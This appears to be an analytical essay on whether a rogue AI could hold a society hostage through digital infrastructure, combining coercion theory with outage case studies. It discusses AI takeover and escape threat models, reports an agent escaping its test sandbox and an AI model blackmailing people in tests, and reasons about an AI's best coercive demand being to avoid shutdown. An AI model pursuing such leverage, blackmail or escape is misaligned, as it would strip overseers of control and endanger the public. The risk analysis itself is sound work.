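# How Much Coercive Leverage Control over Digital Systems Confers

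## What would it mean for a rogue AI to hold a society hostage?

Coercive leverage is the power to make someone do what they otherwise would not by threatening harm or continuing it. Kidnappers have it over a hostage's family, a navy has it over a port it blockades, and criminals gain it over companies with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data so that the criminals can charge for the key. Some accounts of AI catastrophe suppose that a rogue AI could gain coercive leverage over a whole society. A rogue AI is a misaligned system (one with goals its makers did not intend) that acts outside human control.

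The idea is somewhat plausible because so much of daily life relies on computers. Electronic payments, hospital records and mobile networks are dependencies, meaning services that others need to work. A failure in one can spread to the systems that depend on it, which is called a cascade. Computers also control cyber-physical systems such as pumps, robots and power stations, so an attacker with only network access can still stop water or electricity. Buffers are reserves, such as fuel, cash or battery power, that delay the harm after a service stops. Fallbacks are other ways of doing the job while the usual system is down, such as keeping paper records or turning a valve by hand. How long people must rely on buffers and fallbacks depends on the restoration time, which is the time until the service works again without the attacker's help.

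An AI that controlled enough computers could do a great deal of damage. Getting people to obey it is harder, but writing on the subject tends to move quickly from damage to obedience.

### The claim and its assumptions

Holden Karnofsky (2022) set out a detailed version of the claim in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He puts aside why AIs would attack, assumes that AI systems with human-like research and planning abilities coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks who would win.

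Part of Karnofsky's answer is that a very large number of AI copies could be running at once. Suppose that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running it takes about 10^14 operations a second. The hardware that trained the system could then run it for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each. That is roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, before the copies earn any money to rent more machines.

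But the copies would be vulnerable, because most of their servers would sit in a few places that people could attack or switch off. So the AIs need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and build equipment. To get one, they might recruit human allies, or use threats to make political leaders and the heads of AI companies cooperate. They might also get into computer systems worldwide until they could disable or control most other people's equipment. Once a headquarters had enough destructive potential and enough human allies, people would hesitate to attack it, much as they do today with many fairly small countries.

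Holding a society hostage would be difficult for AIs because they would have to coordinate with one another, ideally including the systems people use for defence, and find enough security holes. Finding enough holes seems more plausible now than it did in 2022. DT Next's *Loss of control* reports that in the summer of 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its environment during a cybersecurity test, roamed the internet unnoticed for days and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

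*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why people might be unable to shut down a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. It could spread copies of itself or persuade people to leave it on. It could also hack into critical systems or steal sensitive information to gain bargaining leverage. The hostage idea takes up only one sentence of the paper, which doesn't cover what the AI would ask for or why anyone would agree.

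*Signals in the Noise* (2026), by contrast, assumes that people give the AI system its access, so it doesn't have to break in. In its scenario, a defence ministry hires a vendor to run its military logistics with an AI system, under pressure to deploy fast and with little adversarial testing. The ministry gives the system access to inventories, procurement, transport and budgets. Over six months, the system starts rerouting supplies based on its own assessment of threats, and by then officials can hardly override it without disrupting operations. The system never threatens the ministry, but the ministry has less freedom to act than before.

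*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point about whole societies, arguing that once AI is part of power grids, communications and finance, shutting it down may disrupt civilisation. A 2023 UK government paper had already imagined an AI that people could no longer easily stop because it controlled critical infrastructure. Gizmodo judged that scenario highly unlikely with the technology of the time. A RAND exercise also gave an AI control of robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies.

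Few of these accounts go into much detail. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically leave out the physical steps to catastrophe. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate the economic cost, and two of those concerned the disruption of critical national infrastructure.

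It is also uncertain whether any AI would try to hold a society hostage. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report said that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. *Loss of control*, a problem profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, accepts that AI systems knowingly circumvent restrictions and try to hide misbehaviour, but finds no substantial evidence that they are systematically trying to undermine human control. It is still worth asking how much leverage an AI could gain, because the answer depends mostly on how societies work and only partly on what goals AI systems turn out to have.

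### Damage and leverage

A rogue AI that stopped a country's card payments for a week would do damage, but it would have leverage only if somebody did something for it in order to get the payments back or avoid losing them again.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, written in the 1960s with nuclear weapons in mind, the economist Thomas Schelling separates brute force from coercion, "taking what you want" from "making someone give it to you". Brute force has to overcome the other side's strength, while coercion exploits what the other side wants and fears, and works best when the coercer holds the violence in reserve. His example is Genghis Khan, who began by exterminating the people he defeated and later learned to march captives ahead of his army, so that anyone who resisted would kill them first. Schelling also cites reports that North Korean and Chinese forces quartered prisoners of war near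 strategic targets to inhibit bombing. An AI that ran on the same servers as a hospital network would have similar protection, even if it hadn't planned to.

On this view, coercion requires the victim to cooperate. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners in the *Texas National Security Review*, notes that military professionals dislike this idea and would rather fight an enemy than bargain with one. But Schelling points out that force alone accomplishes only what needs no collaboration. A police officer can knock a man out, but would then have to carry him to jail, so the officer uses a painful hold to make him walk there.

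Hostage-taking suits an AI of middling power, because an AI that could simply take what it wanted would have no use for a bargain. Rendall and colleagues liken human control of a determined superintelligence to gorillas controlling humans. If the comparison is right, such a system probably wouldn't bother with leverage for long. 80,000 Hours similarly suggests that very advanced systems might see as little benefit in trading with people as people see in negotiating with wild animals whose habitat they are destroying. In Schelling's terms, coercion needs interests that are not absolutely opposed, so an AI whose goal is human extinction could not bargain either, since it would have nothing to offer.

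A weaker AI does need things from people. Gruetzemacher (2026) writes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI operating at global scale would depend on data centres, networks, robots, production and power. Until robots can do all the maintenance, people will have to do the rest, and an AI might try to frighten them into it.

To hold a society hostage, an attacker also has to coerce the people who can concede. Schelling writes that the bombs dropped on London in 1940 were meant to terrify Londoners, but to Churchill and the government they were a cause of inefficiency, because frightened people came late to work. The bombing coerced Londoners but only obstructed the government. Similarly, an AI that locked a hospital's records might coerce the hospital's director but not the government, which may be the only body able to grant what the AI asks.

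*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions against treating evidence that a harmful mechanism exists as evidence that it could end in permanent catastrophe. Similarly, evidence that an attacker can cause an outage is not evidence that anyone will obey the attacker. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates this difference. Rendall and colleagues cite it among cases of AI systems knowingly violating rules in pursuit of reward, which doesn't require bargaining with anyone.

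### Deterrence, compellence and assurance

Coercion can aim to stop the other side from acting, which is deterrence, or to make it act or give something up, for which Schelling coined the word compellence in *The Art of Commitment*. Karnofsky's argument contains both. The headquarters that people hesitate to attack is an example of deterrence, and threatening a chief executive until the company hands over servers is compellence. Disabling everyone's equipment so that they cannot fight back is neither, because it works whatever the victims decide.

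Deterrence is easier than compellence. The deterring side can set up its threat, such as a minefield, and wait, and if nothing happens the threat has worked. Compellence needs a deadline, or the victim can put off complying indefinitely, and the deadline has to leave enough time to comply. The victim also has to know how much compliance is enough, which is clearer when the demand is "leave me alone" than when it is "cooperate."

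This suggests that an AI's most promising demand is that people not shut it down, because they could comply by continuing what they were already doing. The advantage shrinks once a shutdown has begun. Schelling notes that deterring someone from continuing an action is partly compellence. The AI would now have to make people change course, and may have to start hurting them to do so.

Any threat also has to be credible, meaning the victim believes the coercer can and will carry it out. Compellent threats are hard to make credible because often the only way to show commitment is to begin the harm, and the coercer must then be able to bear it for as long as the victim holds out. For example, an AI that blacked out a region would have to consider the power supply of its own servers.

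A threat also depends on assurance, the victim's reason to believe that the harm will stop, and not return, if it concedes. People tend to forget this part. "One more step and I shoot" works as a threat only if it implies that standing still is safe. With deterrence, each day that the victim stays back and nobody fires gives the victim a little more evidence of this. Compellence requires the coercer to promise in advance that it will stop and won't come back for more. Schelling thinks such promises are hard to demonstrate without a long record of keeping one's word. Ordinary blackmailers have trouble with this. A rogue AI would have no such record, and people would have found out about it by catching it doing something it was not supposed to do.

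People would also struggle to threaten a rogue AI in return. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that retaliation might matter little to an uncontrolled AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. If so, neither side could easily reassure or restrain the other. Rendall and colleagues fear that both sides might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. The philosopher Simon Goldstein has treated this as a bargaining problem.

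### What the attacker does to the service

This is why a hostage gives the most leverage while the harm can still be undone. Schelling writes that the coercer must be able to stop or reverse a compellent action when the victim complies, "or else there is no inducement". He illustrates this with a film in which a pirate puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The captive says nothing. Both know that he can't reveal the location if he is dead, so the pirate puts the knife away and tries something else.

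By this test, the ways of attacking a digital service differ a good deal.

Withholding a service is the closest fit to hostage-taking. The attacker leaves the service intact but keeps people from using it. Ransomware works this way, and so does the landlord in Schelling's example who turns off the water and electricity and waits for the tenant to leave. The pressure builds slowly, no single moment calls for a violent response, and the landlord can turn everything back on. President Truman used this method on an ally in 1945. French troops had occupied a corner of northern Italy against Allied plans, and Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until those troops left. An AI that already ran a service could withhold it by stopping work.

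An attacker that destroys a service can no longer offer to restore it in exchange for compliance. A wiper, for example, is malicious software that destroys data with no working means of recovery, so the attacker cannot sell the data back. Destruction can still coerce people, but only by making them fear more of it. Schelling says the political target of the Hiroshima bomb was "the survivors in Tokyo". An AI that wrecked one regional network might coerce other regions in the same way, provided they believed that it could wreck their networks too and that obeying would prevent this.

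Disruption is briefer. A website goes down under a flood of traffic, or a control room loses its screens for an afternoon, and the operators restore the service themselves. The harm may be over before anyone could negotiate. Any leverage comes from the threat of another attack, so the attacker has to be able to repeat the disruption after the victim has had a chance to prepare.

Unlike the other threats, a threat to expose secrets doesn't involve stopping a service. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes an AI used inside the company that develops it, which finds compromising information about an employee and uses it to make them argue its case in meetings, widen its access or smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Something like the first step has happened in tests. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang,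 Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4 could resort to blackmail when its assigned goal conflicted with the company's direction. Such a threat loses its value once the attacker publishes the secret. Victims also have little assurance that complying will end the threat, since nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file. The threat targets a person or a firm, and it hurts a society only indirectly, if the person's job gives them enough influence over it.

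### When it pays to concede

The threatened party concedes only if it expects to lose more by refusing than by conceding, where the loss from conceding includes both the concession itself and any harm it still expects afterward.

Write H for the full harm, which is the daily loss multiplied by the number of days until people restore the service or find a way around it. Let p be the chance that the attacker carries out the threat if the victim refuses, and q the chance that the full harm comes anyway if the victim gives in. C is the cost of the concession. Conceding is then the cheaper choice when

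p × H > C + q × H

or, rearranged, when (p − q) × H > C.

In an invented example of the rule, an outage would cost $200 million a day for 10 days, so H is $2 billion. The threat is 80% likely to be real, so the expected cost of refusing is $1.6 billion, which is more than the $1 billion value of what the attacker demands.

| Situation | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of conceding | Cheaper choice |
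|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of the full harm even after conceding | $1.6 billion | $1 billion + $1 billion = $2 billion | Refuse |
| 10% chance of the full harm even after conceding | $1.6 billion | $1 billion + $0.2 billion = $1.2 billion | Concede |
| The same 10% chance, but workarounds halve the harm | $0.8 billion | $1 billion + $0.1 billion = $1.1 billion | Refuse |

The attacker is equally able to cause an outage in the first two rows. The rows differ only in how much the victim trusts it to stop, and that difference reverses the answer when q is 30%. If p and q are equal, the left side of the rearranged rule is zero, so no amount of harm can justify conceding, because conceding doesn't make the harm less likely. This illustrates Schelling's point about assurance.

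The only change in the third row is that people have learned to cope; the attacker is as strong and as trustworthy as before. With q at 10%, the harm has to exceed about $1.43 billion before conceding is the better choice, and at $200 million a day that takes a little over seven days. A country that could restore the service in a week would do better to refuse.

Time matters even more when the service is already down. Refusing then means certain harm for the rest of the outage, so p is 1. If the other numbers stay the same and conceding would restore the service at once, then after four days conceding would avoid $1.2 billion of harm and cost $1.12 billion, so it is still slightly cheaper than refusing. After five days it would avoid $1 billion and cost $1.1 billion, so the attacker has lost its leverage halfway through the outage. The leverage runs out sooner if the victim needs several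 days to restore the systems after conceding.

In real cases, buffers may limit the harm in the first days, but daily harm may grow much larger as stocks run down, so leverage can rise before it falls. Some of the harm may be deaths, which governments do not straightforwardly weigh against money. Conceding can also lead to further demands, and a careful victim would include that risk in C.

Daily losses and restoration times are the easiest terms to estimate, because ordinary outages and past attacks have produced both, and the cause of a failure has only a limited effect on what people lose while it lasts. The record of ransomware victims who paid gives some idea of q, at least for human criminals. Past threats by gangs and governments provide some evidence about p, but when a threat worked, there was no attack to count. For a rogue AI, both p and q have to be estimated by analogy.

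C is the hardest to estimate. A ransom is a definite sum, but the harm from leaving a misaligned AI running, or giving it more computers, could range from very little to the loss of everything. Gruetzemacher's plan for the gravest incidents has governments shut down power and production themselves, and accept catastrophic collateral damage, to prevent an existential outcome. If a government saw its position that way, C would be larger than the harm from almost any outage, and the threat of an outage would not make it give in. A government that considered the AI a nuisance, and believed it could always switch it off next month, might well give in.

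## How fast and how far do digital failures spread?

Past failures suggest how many services can fail at once and how long they stay down. Most were accidents, but this matters little for estimating the losses.

### NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, a hacking group from Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a wiper meant to paralyse Ukrainian banks, firms and government bodies. It reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries, then spread through their networks around the world without anyone directing it. Craig Williams of Cisco's security division Talos, quoted by InsideHook, called it the fastest-spreading malware the company had ever seen and said that by the time victims saw it, their data centres were already gone.

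*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identifies eight large listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya hit directly. The drug maker Merck temporarily stopped manufacturing, research and sales, could not supply some vaccines, and lost about $670 million. FedEx lost $400 million, mostly because its European subsidiary TNT Express could not take or process orders. Six weeks later, TNT's customers still faced delays and its staff still did some work by hand. Hospitals lost a dictation and transcription service run by the software company Nuance. The advertising firm WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully integrated its systems.

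The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million. Computers, phones and gates stopped working at its terminals in the Port of New York and New Jersey, and workers there switched to paper. Maersk's volume still fell by only 20%, and staff handled the remaining 80% manually. The company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days.

The rebuilding nearly failed because at first nobody could find a backup of the servers that record who may use which systems, though Maersk had recent backups of almost all its servers. The company had about 150 of these access servers, which were supposed to back each other up. That arrangement protects a company when one server breaks, but not when the same malware erases them together. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack, according to the trade blog SmarterMSP. The office's connection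 was too slow to send the data to Britain, and none of its staff had a British visa. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) quotes *WIRED* magazine's account that an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London.

Maersk's ten-day recovery took a good deal of luck, as well as money, skilled staff and suppliers who could deliver new equipment, which might be scarce if every large company in a country had to rebuild at once.

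The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. *NotPetya Malware Attack* (Shields, 2022), a student paper, attributes this figure to the White House. The figure usually appears without a breakdown, so it is only a rough guide.

### A ransom note with nothing to sell

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its makers had not designed it to keep track of the codes that would unlock the data, so a victim who paid could not get anything back. In the notation of the previous section, p and q were both 1 for the destroyed data, so victims had no reason to pay.

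The attackers could still have threatened another attack, but a fake ransom note teaches victims that the sender's offers are worthless.

NotPetya also spread well beyond Ukraine, its intended target. Merck and Maersk could not give Russia anything it wanted from Ukraine, so their losses added little to Russia's leverage. An attacker that relies on a cascading failure may not be able to choose who suffers or stop the spread when somebody concedes.

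### What happened to the victims' customers

A cyberattack can cause losses at a company with no infected computers if one of its suppliers stops delivering. Crosignani and colleagues measured these losses by combining company accounts from 2014 to 2018 with a database of nearly a million customer-supplier relationships. They found 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies.

Profits change for many reasons, so the economists used a method called difference-in-differences. It compares how affected firms' profits changed after the attack with how similar, unaffected firms' profits changed over the same period. In their example, two American companies of similar size make medical equipment. One ships with Maersk, which has a Ukrainian subsidiary, and the other with Evergreen Marine, which NotPetya did not hit. If the first company's profits fall by more than the second's, the attack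 on Maersk is a likely reason.

The comparison is fairly convincing because a medical-equipment maker in America had no influence over whether its shipping company had a Ukrainian office. The two groups' profits had also followed similar trends before 2017.

After the attack, the customers' annual operating profit fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to similar firms, a drop equal to about a quarter of the profit that a typical firm in the sample made. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that customers lost $7.3 billion in total, about four times the $1.8 billion lost by the eight companies hit directly. They consider the customer figure conservative.

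The ratio is uncertain because the estimate of 1.3 percentage points has a standard error of 0.6, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.5. Scaling the $7.3 billion in proportion gives a range from under $1 billion to about $14 billion. The two losses add up to $9.1 billion, which is close to the White House figure, but the match doesn't confirm much because the study leaves out Ukrainian and Russian firms, private companies and public bodies.

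Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most. Those with one to four suppliers in the affected industry saw profits fall by 2.9% of assets, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Customers drew on their cash and borrowed more from banks, at higher interest rates, which let them avoid cutting jobs or investment. Within six months they had 13 to 15% more new suppliers in the affected industries than comparable firms. In the following year, they were more likely to drop the supplier whose disruption had affected them.

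The losses then seem to have stopped spreading. Crosignani and colleagues found no effect on the profits of the customers' own customers, and no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers. But this was a temporary shock during an economic expansion, when banks were willing to lend. Firms might pass on more of the harm in a recession, or if their banks' systems were also down.

### The CrowdStrike failure

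On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The failure hit customers with no connection to one another because they all ran the same software and received the same update. Shared software can therefore take down a company and its alternative suppliers at once, so having several suppliers helps little if they all use the same security product.

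Healthcare Brew (2024) reported that the CrowdStrike outage delayed or cancelled thousands of flights, disrupted banking, and led the hospital group Mass General Brigham to cancel its non-emergency surgery. The effects on hospitals varied across the country, according to the American Hospital Association's advisory *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024).

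CrowdStrike corrected the update quickly, but many computers still had to be repaired by hand, as the trade publication DHInsights notes. Recovery was uneven because hospitals with more technicians could repair their machines sooner. Six days after the failure, AHA (2024) praised hospitals for "tremendous progress" in restoring their most important systems, which suggests that some still had work to do.

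Researchers at the University of California San Diego later checked which hospitals' internet-connected services had stopped responding and found disruption at at least 759 US hospitals, 34% of those they examined. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patients (including access to health records and imaging), 169 supported hospital operations and 58 supported research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The median downtime was about five hours, though some services were down for more than 48 (This Week Health, *UCSD Study*, 2025).

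These figures measure lost service rather than harm to patients. A scheduling page that fails for five hours overnight may affect nobody, while a few minutes without a scan could matter a great deal in an emergency. The method would also miss hospital equipment that isn't reachable from the internet.

DHInsights roughly estimates that the accident cost the largest American companies $5 to $10 billion. If that is right, the damage was similar in scale to NotPetya's, although the computers were mostly repairable and the company responsible was trying to help. An attacker could not count on sustaining this kind of damage, because the people who know the software best would be working to stop it.

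### The outages of November 2026

Chiacu, Alper and Stone (2026) reported in *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* that American services failed on every weekday from Thursday, November 12 to Tuesday, November 17, 2026. ABC News collected companies' and agencies' explanations for most of these failures in *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026).

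| Date | Organisation | Effect | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft | Email and other services failed in 74 countries | Defect in a July update |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Flights stopped nationwide | Faulty installation of network equipment |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Online delays at several major banks | Software bug |
| November 16 | United Airlines | Some departures delayed | "Technology issue" |
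| November 17 | Apple | Problems with payments, apps and cloud storage for some users | Internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | Customers could not sign in | "Technical issue" |
| November 17 | National Security Agency | A classified internal network slowed down | Scheduled maintenance |

The Microsoft 365 outage spread from server to server. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that a defect that had caused no trouble for three months made servers freeze under heavy load. Nearly 14% of capacity was already out of service when traffic rose. Each time a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to a working one, which then hit the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. In a later report, Microsoft (2026) said it would normally have handled the maintenance, the extra traffic and the busy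 time of day, even in combination.

In one Microsoft outage, moving traffic away from broken servers, which is usually a good precaution, spread the failure to other servers. It also slowed the recovery, because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back. The defect was months old, so engineers could not simply undo a recent change and had to write a new update. The collapse took two hours, and the outage lasted about a day. Trading algorithms can fail together even faster, but in both cases how long people go without the service depends much more on how long the repair takes than on how fast the systems fail.

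The air traffic failure began when one new device at a remote site flooded the FAA's network with messages. In MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, blames a technician who forced the installation through despite a flaw in the line. The contractor L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of equipment. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the FAA stopped flights nationwide. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) reports that the stop lasted about five hours and was the longest since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

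Much of this disruption came from a precautionary shutdown. The signals were intermittent and five of the centres kept theirs, but the FAA could not tell when to trust the system, so it treated all of it as unsafe. Emerson Brooking, a security expert interviewed in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026), expects the same in a major cyberattack, with responders taking more systems offline in case the attacker reaches them. An attacker could therefore cause more disruption than it could cause directly. But people can end a precautionary shutdown as soon as they trust their equipment again, so the attacker has little to offer them.

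The effects of the JPMorgan bug spread by another route, since the delay affected other banks whether or not they had the same bug. This resembles the supply-chain losses after NotPetya, except that the effects appeared in hours rather than months.

Officials found no sign that the outages were deliberate or connected. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports testimony to this effect on November 18 from the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia. They testified within days of the outages, but later detailed accounts from Microsoft and the FAA support their testimony on the two largest failures. For several of the smaller ones, the public evidence is little more than a short company statement.

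The officials suggested that ageing equipment, new AI capabilities and a rise in security updates had played a part. An update that closes a security hole can also break something that depends on the old version, so AI that finds many holes could cause more outages by prompting more updates, even if it isn't used in an attack.

Many people suspected an attack anyway, and members of both parties in Congress asked for briefings. A would-be coercer could exploit this confusion by claiming responsibility for an accident. But an attacker that really had caused an outage would need to prove it, or people might blame another bad update.

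### Do most cascades stop early?

Some mathematical models suggest that cascades could go much further than in any of these cases. Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) studied pairs of networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communications network that controls it, which needs the grid's electricity.

Start with a single network of randomly linked nodes, where a node works only if it is connected to the main cluster. Let k be the average number of links per node and p the share of nodes that survive an initial random failure. The share S that still works at the end is then given by

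S = p × (1 − e^(−kS)).

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. As p falls, the network shrinks gradually, and the cluster disappears when p drops below 1/k. With four links per node, this happens when more than 75% of the nodes are lost.

Now pair each node with one in a second network of the same kind, and suppose that neither can work without the other. A node now needs a link to the working cluster in its own network, and its partner needs one too, so the bracket appears twice:

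S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))²

With four links per node, the pair of networks collapses after losing only about 39% of the nodes in one of them. The collapse is sudden, with about 31% of nodes still working just before the threshold and almost none just past it. This happens because a failed power station disconnects some communications equipment, which disables more power stations, and so on until almost nothing works.

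The model leaves out most of what limits failures in real infrastructure. Each node fails as soon as its partner does, with no batteries or fuel tanks to delay the effect. Each node also has exactly one partner, so nobody can find another supplier or turn a valve by hand, and nobody repairs anything. If real infrastructure did behave like this, a rogue AI might need to disable only part of it to stop the rest, but 39% would still be a very large initial loss.

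Other models represent a particular system more closely. MBA NewsLink's *New York Fed Warns of Financial System ‘Pre-Mortem’ Cyber Risk* covers a study by the economists Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee of the network American banks use to pay one another. They estimated that a cyberattack that impaired any one of the five most active banks would affect 38% of the network on average. That is a lot of disruption from one failure, but the estimate assumes the attack succeeds and doesn't show that the whole system would stop.

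Luiijf and colleagues instead collected reports of real infrastructure failures. Their records suggest that most cascades stop early. The cases above mostly fit this pattern. NotPetya's effects were visible among the victims' customers but not among those customers' own customers, and the delays at JPMorgan spread to other banks without stopping payments across the economy. People had time to switch suppliers, borrow money or do the work on paper, and the models leave out all of these responses.

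Public records of digital failures have two selection biases that push in opposite directions. A failure that ends inside one company's server room rarely makes the news, so a collection of public reports will miss many of the shortest cascades and make the average one look longer than it is. The second is survivorship bias, because people can compile records only where enough has survived to keep them. No modern society has yet gone through a digital failure that it could not recover from, so the worst possible case is missing from the data whether it is nearly impossible or just hasn't happened yet.

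Small samples make this worse. Suppose researchers had records of 100 independent cascades, all of which stopped before causing a general collapse. At the usual 95% confidence level, the chance that the next one would not stop could still be as high as about 3%. Very large failures matter most here, and there are only a handful of them. With three cases, the chance could be as high as 63%. The count alone can't rule that out, but the true figure is probably far lower, given what is known about how people limited the damage.

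The largest gap in knowledge concerns long power cuts, which can kill people and would affect most other services at once. In 2018 a US federal advisory council studied an outage "beyond modern experience". According to Skinner, it concluded that a hospital might get its electricity back first and still be unable to open because the water and sewage systems it relied on were down. The council could not say with confidence how such failures would unfold, because too little was known about how sectors depend on one another and how long each could manage without power.

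Past accidents may also be a poor guide to deliberate attacks. CrowdStrike, Microsoft and the FAA each had to find and fix a single mistake, and it stayed fixed. An attacker could keep causing new failures while people were repairing the old ones, and could wait to attack until cash, staff or spare parts were already short.

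## What do flash crashes show about harm at machine speed?

Automated trading can go wrong faster than any of the systems described so far, because programs react to each other's trades within milliseconds. In the flash crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour.

### May 6, 2010

The table covers the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies and the E-mini, a futures contract whose value tracks the S&P 500 share index. The Dow figures are from *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, by Mary Schapiro (2010), who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. The futures figures are from a later joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

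| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | The Dow is down 1.5% on a day of worry about Greece's finances |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:42 | The Dow is down 3.9% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the futures price steadies |
| 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low, down 9.2% |
| About 2:49 | The Dow has regained 543 of the 573 points it lost in the five minutes before the low |
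| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the drop |
| 4:00 | The Dow closes down 3.2% |

The fund company was selling futures to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much, bought some of the contracts and soon sold them again, often to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would aim to sell 1,800 in the next. If traders then passed contracts back and forth until a minute's volume reached 40,000, it would aim to sell 3,600, even though no new buyers wanted to keep them.

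There were not enough buyers for the program's sales. High-frequency traders and similar firms never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050, worth less than $60 million. At the start of the day, offers to buy had covered more than 100 times as many contracts. Other traders had been buying the cheap futures and selling shares in the companies those futures tracked, which spread the fall to the stock market.

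The automatic pause lasted five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades went through until an auction had set a new price.

Shares kept falling for longer. Some firms that usually buy them had withdrawn, and the fall triggered investors' standing orders to sell at whatever price they could get. For a few of those orders, the only buyers left were firms that had posted token offers to buy at a penny, never expecting anyone to accept. Procter & Gamble briefly lost about 37% of its value. Another stock opened above $40, sold for a cent, and closed above $40.

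After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price before the plunge. Schapiro counted 286 securities with cancelled trades. An investor who had sold at 55% below the pre-plunge price did not get the sale cancelled.

The futures pause may have worked so well because E-minis trade on only one exchange, so pausing it stopped all trading in them. Shares trade on many exchanges, so when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares that were falling quickly, by switching them from automatic trading to a manual auction, orders could still go to other exchanges that were trading at full speed. According to Schapiro, some people thought the slowdown had drained buyers from the market, and others thought it had attracted them.

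### The dispute over causes

Five days after the crash, Schapiro could not attribute it to any one cause. The SEC had found no sign of hackers or of the mistyped order the press had suspected. The joint report later put the fund company's sale at the start of the sequence, and researchers have debated that account since.

Menkveld and Yueshen, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues cite, think that the usual link between the price of the futures and that of a fund holding the same shares may have broken down. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found unusual trading in the hours before the sale, which suggests that the market was already fragile. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) describes Cespa and Foucault's theory that when fewer people trade, traders learn less from prices about what an asset is worth, so even fewer are willing to trade.

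Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, and of the accounts behind them. They checked second by second how high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices, and found the same relationship during the crash as before it. Only the slower market makers changed their behaviour. If that is right, the fastest programs were working normally in a market that could not absorb the sale.

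The market recovered long before anyone could explain the crash. The futures exchange only had to pause trading long enough for buyers to return, whereas Microsoft's engineers had to write a new update to end their outage.

### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and most of its trades stood. SEC (2013) traced the loss to new software that Knight had installed incorrectly. Knight's order-routing program no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders to the exchanges. It sent over 4 million while processing 212 customer orders.

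Another Knight system had sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning an error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had never designed those messages as alerts. Knight relied on people to notice problems, whereas the futures exchange's safeguard in 2010 halted trading automatically within the same second that it detected trouble.

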